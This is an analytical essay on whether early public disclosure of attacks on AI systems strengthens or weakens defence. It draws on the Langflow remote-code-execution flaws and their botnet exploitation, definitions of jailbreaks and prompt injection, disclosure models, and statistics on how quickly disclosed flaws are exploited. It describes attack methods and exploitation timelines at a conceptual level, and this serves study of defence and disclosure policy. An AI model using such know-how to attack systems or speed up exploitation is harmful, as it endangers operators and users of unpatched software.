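# Whether early disclosed attacks on AI systems strengthen or weaken later defence

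## What counts as an early disclosed attack, and how its effect is judged

A disclosed attack on an AI system is an attack, or a working demonstration of one, whose existence or method has become known beyond the attacker. It may be a researcher's prompt that makes a chatbot answer a question it should refuse, a break-in at a company that runs AI software, or one state's sabotage of another's AI project. The disclosure is "early" if it comes while developers are still building the systems or organisations are still adopting them, so it can still affect later defence. Defenders learn what to repair from a disclosure, but other attackers also learn what to try. Which effect is larger may depend on the sort of attack, where the flaw was and who could fix it.

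### The Langflow case

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) recounts that he and his colleagues at the security firm Horizon3.ai noticed within a few minutes of opening Langflow's source code that its server would run code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. They reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. Langflow's maintainers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The flaw was added to CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, on 7 April. Two days later another researcher published working attack code, and Horizon3.ai then published its own full account.

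The copying began within two days, when decoy servers belonging to the SANS Institute, a security training body, received scans for the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers* (2025). Some of the scans tried to fetch a file of passwords. SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet* reports that by June the operators of Flodrix, a network of hijacked machines that mainly floods targets with traffic, were using one of the published exploits to take over Langflow servers. The monitoring company GreyNoise recorded attempts to exploit the flaw from more than 370 internet addresses in a month.

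So operators who installed version 1.3.0 were better off than before, while those who did not faced attackers who no longer had to discover anything themselves. The search engine Censys showed about 470 Langflow servers open to the internet in early May and more than 1,600 in June, but neither outlet could establish how many still ran a vulnerable version.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, a trained model or an organisation that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) borrows finer distinctions from ordinary cybersecurity, which fit the Langflow case well. The weakness, a general type of fault, was running outsiders' code without isolating it. The vulnerability was a particular server address where this could happen. The botnet operators' campaign was an attack, and each server they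 captured was an incident. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or blocks the way to it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. Horizon3.ai's private report to the maintainers was the first step in this process.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. An n-day is a disclosed vulnerability that operators have not yet fixed everywhere. Actual usage is looser. The *zero day attack* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown", without specifying to whom. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists three competing definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack. The definitions differ on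 whether the vendor, the public or the attacker knew first, and on whether a fix existed.

The choice of definition changes how another Langflow flaw is classified. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) carries the zero-day label, although the Initiative had reported the flaw to the maintainers almost six months earlier. Under the narrow definition, which captures surprise, the flaw was no longer a zero-day when the advisory was published. Under one of the broader definitions, it became a zero-day at publication because the public learned of it before a fix existed. That definition captures the position of operators who have no fix to install. The only remedy offered here was to restrict access to the product.

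A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, that the system follows as if its user had given it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes much the same distinction but uses the terms "direct prompting attacks" and "indirect prompt injection". Adversarial training, a common repair, means training a model on examples of attacks so that it resists them.

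### Demonstrations, intrusions and sabotage

When a researcher demonstrates an attack, the researcher knows about it first and the developer second. The public and other attackers then get the full method at the same time, on a date the researcher can largely choose and often before the attack has harmed anyone. The order is less clear in practice. On 28 February 2025, before any fix existed, Horizon3.ai added the Langflow exploit to the testing product it sells. The fix was then in Langflow's public code for 26 days before the maintainers released it, and during that time anyone who compared the old code with the new could have worked out the flaw.

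In an intrusion, the attacker knows first, the victim finds out later or never, and the developer and the public depend on the victim or an outside investigator for what they learn. Often they learn that an attack happened well before they learn how. In May 2025, for example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. SecurityWeek noted that no details of the attacks were available at the time, and the botnet campaign came to light in June. Knowing only that an attack happened helps an imitator less than a published method would, but it gives defenders evidence of what attackers find worth doing, which a demonstration cannot. Bieringer and colleagues think that, for AI, this evidence is more valuable than what a demonstration shows. They argue that because virtually every model has potential vulnerabilities, a reporting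 system should collect the ones that attackers actually exploit.

A sabotage strike is a deliberate attack, digital or physical, meant to delay or damage an AI project. The literature discusses such strikes mainly as proposals. Nobody files a report beforehand, and there is no embargo. The victim sees the damage first and may take it for an accident. The attacker's identity may come out much later, or the attacking state may announce itself to make the strike a warning. Bystanders might learn only that projects like theirs are targets, with no method to copy and no patch to install. The attacker may also have used up an exploit that would have been worth more later. How a botnet spreads through unpatched servers is therefore weak evidence about how a government laboratory would respond to sabotage.

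### Where the flaw sits

The Langflow flaws were in ordinary software around a model, not in the model itself. A web application with no AI could have had the same flaws. Engineers can find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack fails.

Flaws in the trained model itself are harder to repair. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, trace them to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so there is no single line of code to correct. Repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its legitimate work, or may not be feasible. Developers may then keep a model online with a known flaw and try to limit the harm. The workshop behind the report met in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants were not describing today's chatbots. Bieringer and colleagues reach a similar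 view in a later paper that does cover language models. They point out that an embargo assumes that a fix will follow, and they regard responsible disclosure for AI flaws as an open problem.

The two papers seem to disagree about how widely an attack applies. Bieringer and colleagues consider the weaknesses largely independent of the model, so a publication about one model informs attackers about many. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks and repairs may not transfer well even between versions of a single model, for example where organisations have each tuned a copy on their own data. Both can be right, because models can share a type of weakness even if the particular input that exploits it in one may not work on another.

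The weak point can also be in the organisation, such as a password left in a settings file, a forgotten server, or an unread inbox for security reports. Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which staff assumed that AI security was another team's job. People easily confuse where the weak point is. For example, practitioners tend not to distinguish between two kinds of model theft. A thief can query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers, or can break into the company and copy the file. The company loses its model either way, but limits on queries do nothing to stop someone from copying the file.

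### Who can install a fix

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, and attackers then lose access to the old version too. While it works on a better fix, the developer can add filters or close an attacker's account.

Operators who run the software themselves must each install the fix. CERT/CC distinguishes between whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, and whether the people running the software have deployed it. For a hosted model, a fix is deployed almost as soon as it is ready. For Langflow, the delay between the two gave botnet operators an opportunity. CERT/CC calls a flaw a "forever day" if a fix is never deployed, because the vendor has dropped the product or no longer exists, or because the operator decides against installing it.

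Published weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are the hardest case because a developer can release a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A hospital running a copy for its doctors wants the developer's fix, but the fix may not work if the hospital has tuned its copy, and it may be unclear who is responsible for repairing the flaw. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose keeps the old copy, which adversarial training of the next release does not change.

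Many real systems combine self-run software with hosted models. Langflow servers are self-run, but Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) points out that their operators typically store access keys on them for hosted models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An intruder who takes over the server can also take the keys, and no repair to the hosted models would have kept the intruder out.

### Five measures of "stronger"

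Whether publishing an attack helps defenders on balance depends on conditions such as whether a fix exists. It also depends on what "stronger" means, since there are at least five things to measure.

1. The success rate of the same attack, repeated against the repaired system. Defenders find this the easiest to improve, because they know exactly what they have to block.
2. The success rate of a new attack. The relevant opponent is an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack after seeing the defence.
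3. The cost of finding a new attack, in skilled hours, money or queries to the model. If the cost rises steeply, a defence has achieved something even though attackers still get through in the end.
4. The length of the exposure window, which runs from the moment attackers can use a flaw to the moment a given system is fixed.
5. The money and staff that organisations commit to security. This is an input, and it can grow without any of the other four improving.

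The fourth needs care because the start of the window is often debatable. A second Langflow flaw, which its finder reported in February 2026, illustrates the usual calculation. Sysdig, a company that sells security monitoring, set up decoy servers and recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw about 20 hours after the public advisory, when no exploit code was publicly available. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install patches at about 20 days. Even here the starting date is uncertain, because Sysdig dates the advisory to 17 March and the finder dates it to 16 March. The start is harder to settle for the 2025 flaw, because Sunkavally found the vulnerable code in Langflow's earliest versions, which were two years old by then. Anyone who looked could have used it, so strictly the window had been open all that time, and publication increased the number of people who knew.

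The same pair of flaws shows how one disclosure can improve the first measure and leave the second unchanged. The 2025 patch put the vulnerable address behind a login, so the original attack stopped working for outsiders on any server that had the patch. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) identifies the finder of the second flaw as Aviral Srivastava. He then noticed another address that also accepted program code and passed it on to be run without isolation. On HackerNoon, he reports that his attack succeeded in all six runs on version 1.7.3, the latest stable release at the time. The maintainers could not put this address behind a login too, because they keep it open so that the public can talk to chatbots built with Langflow. Srivastava does not report trying his attack on a version from before the 2025 patch, so its earlier success rate is unknown, but the patch cannot have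 lowered it, because the rate afterwards was 100%.

On the third measure, the 2025 disclosure may even have done harm. Srivastava writes that when he audits a program, he starts with what its developers have already fixed and then searches for the same pattern in places they did not check. That made the second flaw easier to find, and an attacker can read old patches just as well. His account also offers slight evidence on the fifth measure. The maintainer who handled his report in March 2026, some ten months after CISA had listed the first flaw, told him that the security process was new to them. Langflow may have invested little in the meantime, or the maintainer may just have taken over the job recently.

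## When publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

Computer security and the armed forces have opposite rules of thumb about secrecy. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, because if outsiders can read how a system works, some will help repair it. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" reflects the assumption that outsiders are enemies. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to work out when each rule holds. He separates two effects of a disclosure. It may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem.

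Disclosure can help defenders a lot or a little, and the same is true for attackers, which gives four cases. In the open-source case, defenders gain a lot and attackers little. In the military case, attackers gain a lot and defenders little. Swire calls the case where both gain a lot information sharing, and the case where both gain little the public domain. The 2025 Langflow disclosure looks like information sharing, since operators learned that they had to update and a botnet got a working exploit. Ideally only the operators would have heard about it, but no private message could have reached them all, because anyone can download Langflow and run it without telling its maintainers. Langflow therefore meets the conditions under which Swire expects publication to help defence most, as it has many users, no channel that reaches only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can order a repair.

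A company that hosts its own chatbot is closer to the military case, because there is one defender, everyone knows who it is, and its managers can order the repair. In Swire's model, that is a reason to report a jailbreak privately. But secrecy works best against a first attack, and an attacker who can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program again and again learns what the defender was hiding. Swire's draft had a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), which also points out that he ranks his factors only as high or low, without numbers. L is high for a chatbot, since anyone can type in a prompt and read the result, so there is reason to doubt that a privately reported jailbreak will stay private for long.

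### When a government should publish a weakness

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue that when a government should release information terrorists could use depends on whether it already knows where the weak points are.

In Shapiro and Siegel's model, the government and terrorists both search a finite set of targets, and releasing general information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who search for longer may find a more damaging target, but they also spend more money and give the government time to protect what they would have attacked. Eventually they stop and attack the best target they have found. If the government's side searches much faster, long searches are not worthwhile, so the terrorists attack early and rarely hit anything valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, any release does harm. Shapiro and Siegel consider it normal for the government's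 side to be much faster, because a government can draw on universities and industry while most terrorist groups have few analysts. In one of their examples, two academics used published performance data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could exploit the US border check by degrading their prints. The academics also found a remedy that helped even against terrorists who knew how the system worked, which was to scan more fingers from anyone whose prints were poor.

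If the government knows of a particular weakness, publishing it makes terrorists more likely to learn of it, but may also make an attack less likely to succeed, because more people work on the defence. The expected loss depends on the product of these two chances, so publication reduces it if the chance of success falls by a larger factor than the chance of discovery rises. Publication adds little risk if the terrorists probably know already. As a rough test, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking how visible the weakness is. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals through a city, whereas it would take research to discover that airport swabs miss a certain explosive. If there are several targets, the government must also consider that protecting one may send the attackers to another that it values more.

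One compromise is to tell only the owner of the target. Shapiro and Siegel think this works better for a particular weakness than for general information, because the government at least knows whom to tell. But the owner may still do nothing. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat that power plants must be able to withstand, it left out some weapons that intelligence assessments had included, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Publishing a weakness can put pressure on the owner that a private warning does not. It can also hurt the person who authorises it. Of the 186 homeland security officials whom Shapiro and Siegel surveyed, 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. Companies also have a competitive motive to disclose or stay silent, which Swire treats separately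 in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

The assumption that defenders search faster was easier to make in 2010. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on how laboratories should release AI models, describes AI agents that let many actors find the same flaw independently and cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders can use the same capabilities to find and patch flaws first, but leaves open which side gains more. One disadvantage it mentions is that defenders in critical sectors need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not.

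### The factors for a piece of research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the fullest list of factors in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision used arguments from computer security, and the paper examines whether those arguments apply to AI.

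To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. The next question is whether attackers can use the knowledge. That depends on whether they come across the publication and understand it, and on whether it contains everything an attack requires or only one piece. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, for instance when a detector's design shows how to evade it. Publication therefore most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can apply a method but could not have found it. Ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill.

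The first two questions also apply to defenders. Would they have had the insight, or known of the danger, without the publication? Can they use it? Shevlane and Dafoe add three more.

- How many additional people or organisations will work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist? This depends on whether the weakness is superficial or part of the system's foundations, whether detecting the attack is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is so powerful that it would overwhelm any defence.
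- How easily does the solution spread? One organisation may be able to impose it centrally, or a large number of people may each have to act, at a cost that can be trivial or prohibitive.

Publishing can do more good or more harm when the potential damage is greater, so the decision matters more for a flaw in Facebook than for one in a small website. Researchers can also publish in part, giving the insight without the code, or the code without a trained model. For example, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reported real flaws privately and published anonymised outcomes and overall analyses, but withheld the targets, the exploit instructions and the patches. Withholding these details makes it harder for other researchers to rerun the experiments.

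### Why AI research looked less favourable than software

Ordinary software does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers may well find the flaw without the publication, because people are always attacking software. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, a flaw that could be completely fixed only by replacing the locks.

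Shevlane and Dafoe compared misuse of AI to flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix once published. In one of their cases, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful ability that nobody can patch. Detection is only a partial defence. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reported that articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for faked voices might require monitoring people's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

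Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion does not apply directly to attacks on AI systems, because their cases involve people using a working AI system against society. A jailbreak or prompt injection exploits a flaw in the AI system itself. Developers and operators can do something about that flaw without changing public habits, such as how people use the telephone, though a complete fix may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe probably also overestimated how easily software can be fixed, as Langflow's incomplete patch of 2025 suggests. Their list of factors holds up better than their general conclusion about AI research, because the factors lead to different conclusions for different AI systems.

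### A worked illustration

As an illustration, let q be the chance that attackers already know a flaw, g the share of systems fixed after a private report, and f the share fixed after publication. If the finder reports privately, the remaining harm is q(1 − g), because attackers must know the flaw and find a system that still has it. If the finder publishes, attackers are certain to know the flaw, so the remaining harm is 1 − f.

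| q | g | f | Harm after private report | Harm after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Publication is better whenever f is greater than 1 − q(1 − g). With q = 0.3 and g = 0.5 the threshold is 0.85, so publication has to get more than 85% of systems fixed when a private report would get half of them fixed. In the third row, attackers are more likely to know the attack already, and the same publication becomes worthwhile. It loses its advantage in the fourth row, where a private report already gets most systems fixed.

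This is Shapiro and Siegel's trade-off for a single target, with the strong added assumptions that attackers who know the flaw attack every unfixed system, all systems matter equally, a fix works completely, and a private report does not leak. The comparison also covers only one moment and ignores whatever either side learns about similar flaws.

The assumption about leaks is weak for open-source software, because the fix itself can reveal the flaw, as Langflow's could have done before its release. Defenders also can't simply look up q. Aitel (2004), a security specialist who objected to Swire's draft on a mailing list, pointed out that people may not notice a computer break-in the way they would notice a stolen chair, so a defender who has seen no attacks cannot conclude that q is low.

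Cheap AI search probably raises q, which favours publication. But *The Oracle's Gambit* also describes models that can exploit disclosed flaws on their own, so attackers may arrive while f is still low. The paper proposes giving defenders access to a new model before its general release, so that for a while they can search with a better tool than attackers have.

### A chatbot, an agent framework and open weights

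For a hosted chatbot there is only one system to fix, so g and f are better read as the chance that the developer has a working fix in place. A conscientious developer does the same work whether the report is private or public. If g and f are both 0.95 and q is 0.3, the remaining harm is 0.015 after a private report and 0.05 after publication. If the developer ignores the private report, g is zero and the remaining harm is 0.3, so publication is better even if f is only 0.8. This supports reporting privately with a deadline. Publication may also warn other developers whose models share the weakness, which a private report to one company would not do.

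The case is harder to judge for agent frameworks that operators run themselves, such as Langflow. If maintainers include a fix in a routine update without explaining it, only operators who update routinely get it. Publication gives the others a reason to install it, though they take time to do so. With q at 0.3, the risk remaining after a private report is at most 0.3, even if nobody installs the fix, so publication cannot do better until f exceeds 0.7. Sysdig's median of about 20 days for installing patches would put f at roughly 0.5 after 20 days. Publication therefore probably makes things worse for the first few weeks, and attackers do use that time, as they did with the second Langflow flaw. The case for publishing depends on the benefit in later months and on the difficulty of keeping an open-source fix quiet.

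With an open-weight model, the effect of publication depends on who is running the copy. An operator who wants a fix, such as a hospital, is in much the same position as a Langflow operator. People who want to jailbreak the model keep their old copies, for which g and f are both zero, so the formula gives q after a private report and 1 after publication. By this measure publication can only do harm, but the harm may be small because q may already be near 1. A person with a private copy can try prompts for as long as they like, and no developer can close their account. The formula leaves out the benefits, which are that the developer can take the attack into account before releasing the next set of weights and other people can prepare defences that do not depend on the model.

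### Brittle attacks and imperfect fixes

Before the release of ChatGPT, a March 2022 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a respectable case for including working exploits more often when disclosing attacks on machine learning. The brief, *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), found that such attacks tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher might hide it from an image-recognition system, but a single frame from a bad angle could reveal it. Many models were also tailored to their users, so an attack on one copy might not work on another. Lohn and Hoffman therefore thought publishing exploits was less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software. It could also help defenders, because an operator could find out whether a copy was vulnerable only by trying the attack.

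Lohn and Hoffman were gloomier about fixes, which they expected to be slow and partial. In one competition to protect image classifiers, the winning entry was trained on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its largest product at the time, but decided that retraining the model was not worth the estimated $4.6 million. Some defences against one type of attack made another type easier. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should tell users how to limit the damage, since vendors might have no patch to offer.

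The argument that exploits are safe to publish because they seldom work has aged worse. It is weak for chatbots, although it may still hold for attacks that have to fool a camera. Lighting and camera angles do not affect a jailbreak typed into a chatbot, and a low success rate matters less when the attacker can try again. An attack that works one time in ten would be a poor way to hide a launcher, but someone who makes twenty independent attempts on a chatbot has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone can also copy a published prompt without understanding it.

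Researchers still criticise attacks in other areas as unrealistic. Zhang's May 2026 position paper, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, cites a review that found weak or flawed evaluation in many papers on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. Another review found that attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single example.

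The pessimistic view of fixes has held up better. Developers can now put a filter in front of a hosted model without retraining it, so the $4.6 million figure is a poor guide to the cost of a repair. But Bieringer and colleagues still considered disclosure without a reliable fix an open problem in 2024, and a filter that stops one attack may not stop a variation on it.

### More papers on attack than on defence

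Shevlane and Dafoe's question of how many people a publication prompts to work on a solution is difficult to answer directly, but Zhang offers an indirect measure. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which review mature research areas, by their main contribution. Excluding duplicates and works that were mainly neither attack nor defence, such as surveys and benchmarks, left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

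Zhang also counted papers in other surveys and could calculate a ratio of attack to defence papers for 15 of them, with a mean of 2.15. The mean gives a small survey with a lopsided count as much weight as a large one. In total, the 15 surveys have 627 papers on attack and 374 on defence, or about 1.7 to 1.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies widely between reviews, so the overall ratio depends a good deal on which reviews are in the sample. A review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see inside it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. A review of certified robustness, which looks for mathematical guarantees against attack, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The ratio also varies by venue. Security venues had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, and AI venues had 1.12. The ratio was 3.5 at the security conference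 USENIX Security, while NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published slightly more on defence.

Zhang blames incentives. An attack paper has to break one system once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks on many models without making them less useful. If this plausible explanation is right, publishing an attack may attract more people to the next attack than to the repair. The count cannot show that, because it does not cover what happened after any particular disclosure. It also leaves out repairs that companies make without writing a paper. Zhang concedes that in some areas the shortage may be of engineering rather than research. For example, protecting a chip whose physical emissions reveal the model running on it may require new hardware.

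## How quickly disclosed flaws in AI software are exploited

An attacker who wants to break into a server through an unreported flaw must find the flaw, work out how to reach it from outside, write a reliable exploit and locate servers to use it on. Each kind of disclosure reduces this work. An advisory names the product, the affected versions and usually the type of flaw, so the attacker has to search only a small part of the program. A patch narrows the search further, to the lines the developers changed. If demonstration code, called a proof of concept, is published, the attacker may only need to adapt it and find targets.

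Language models mainly shorten the step from patch to exploit. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, used a model to turn the published changes from several patches to React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced engineers used to need days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand has more than ten years' experience, so his time is probably closer to the best case than the average. Attackers also use models to work on disclosed flaws. Google found, according to SecurityWeek, that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities and check whether demonstration code worked.

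Exploit code needs to be checked because much of it is bad. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, counted more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities registered in 2025. It linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

### How many flaws attackers use

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a study by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The study covered disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly new entries in the CVE register rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or from about 11 a month to about 18.

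Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if someone attacked it before a patch was publicly available. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. Subtracting them from all exploited flaws leaves the n-days, which rose from roughly 3 a month to nearly 7. Google's researchers suggest that n-days account for most of the growth, and that attackers may be using language models to turn patches and advisories into exploits. The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that attackers had twice as many disclosures to choose from.

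Google also tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 disclosures were in frameworks for building agents, such as Langflow. Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the 2,076, including one flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes a company's requests on to AI models, and two in Langflow. One of the Langflow flaws is the 2025 flaw that the Flodrix botnet used. At a rate of 0.23%, attackers would have used about five of the 2,076, so Google's count is not evidence that they single out AI software.

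The flaws are often familiar. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two critical ones that the security firm Check Point examined, both well-understood types of error such as missing permission checks. LiteLLM's developers could fix them in an ordinary update. These figures therefore cover the software around models and do not show how fast people copy a jailbreak.

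### How long attackers take

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

This is consistent with Google's finding that exploitation is rare. Google's 0.23% is an estimate of how likely attackers are to use a newly disclosed flaw. VulnCheck's median is the time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation. It includes flaws that had been public for years before anyone noticed an attack, but excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it can fall even if the average disclosure becomes less risky.

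The companies also disagree on what counts as an exploited vulnerability. VulnCheck, which gathers reports from many outside sources, recorded 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, seven times Google's figure, and another 495 in the first half of 2026. A third of the 2026 cases were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity that were exploited in 2025. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in half a year, whereas Google had confirmed a handful in 20 months. Part of the gap must come from how much evidence each company requires before it counts a flaw as exploited.

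The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), grouped in the table, help explain the falling median. The table's first row includes two flaws that had no published entry.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
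| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In both periods, evidence of exploitation had appeared for 38% or 39% of the exploited flaws by the end of the first month. The median must therefore have fallen because of flaws that attackers reached later, particularly because a smaller share of flaws were more than a year old. This makes the fall weak evidence that attackers are exploiting new disclosures sooner. The second row is better evidence, because VulnCheck recorded almost as many cases in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, which agrees with the rise in n-days in Google's data.

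Attacks on or before publication show no such rise. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that their share was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 looks like the unusual year. Garrity also finds that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication has stayed at roughly 200, while total disclosures grew by 45% in six months. He warns that evidence often surfaces late, so the newest figures will probably rise.

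By Garrity's measure, vulnerabilities found with AI assistance have not yet been unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. But they can act quickly when a flaw is useful to them. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, and according to Google's data, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups had done so by the seventh day.

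### What a faster exploit is worth

How much an attacker gains by being early depends on how quickly operators patch. Suppose 10,000 installations have a flaw when the developer publishes a fix, and operators patch half of the remaining ones every 10 days. After t days, 10,000 × 2^(−t/10) are still unpatched. An exploit ready on day 4 would work on about 7,600 installations, roughly six times as many as the 1,250 still unpatched on day 30.

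Organisations usually take longer than ten days to install patches. Sysdig's median was about 20 days. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports a median of 43 days, from Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites the same study and gives a median of 32 days for the previous year.

| Days until operators have fixed half | Open on day 4 | Open on day 30 | Ratio |
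|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,600 | 1,250 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 8,700 | 3,500 | 2.5 |
| 43 | 9,400 | 6,200 | 1.5 |

Attackers gain more from speed when operators patch quickly. When operators patch slowly, an attacker without a language model can start a month after a flaw is disclosed and still find most targets unpatched.

In practice, operators don't patch at a constant rate. Simulint reports that 60% to 70% of known exploited vulnerabilities are still open after a week, which is close to the 62% that the 10-day curve predicts. After 28 days, Simulint reports 35% still open, while the curve predicts 14%. The 35% can't be measuring the same thing as the 43-day median, which would leave more than half still open at 28 days. Careful operators patch early and the rest take a long time, so a late exploit reaches more open installations than the 10-day curve suggests. The illustration also assumes that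 a fix exists on the first day. If the details leak before a fix exists, all 10,000 installations are open and operators can only add filters or take their systems offline.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

The PHP security emergency of October 2026 is a useful test of what attackers do with hints that leak before a patch, although PHP is a general programming language for websites and has no particular connection with AI software. It also shows how language models can make an old weakness urgent. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but did not at first consider it a cause for concern. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, partly using OpenAI's models, found that two flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server.

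The maintainers had agreed an embargo with the companies that distribute PHP. *PHP2Shell*, by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, reconstructs what happened next from the PHP Foundation's account and Fastly's traffic records. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the register numbers of the two flaws began to circulate on forums and social media, without technical details. At 19:30 PHP's maintainers announced an urgent release and brought it forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

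Fastly saw the first tool named after the flaws at 03:59 on 21 October, about 13 hours after the numbers leaked and eight hours after the video. By the release, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools. The order of events suggests that the video mattered more than the numbers, though Fastly declines to speculate about what prompted any particular tool. Chainguard, a software distributor, published versions containing the fix at 07:41, more than six hours before the release. Attackers could then study the fix, but the scanning had already begun.

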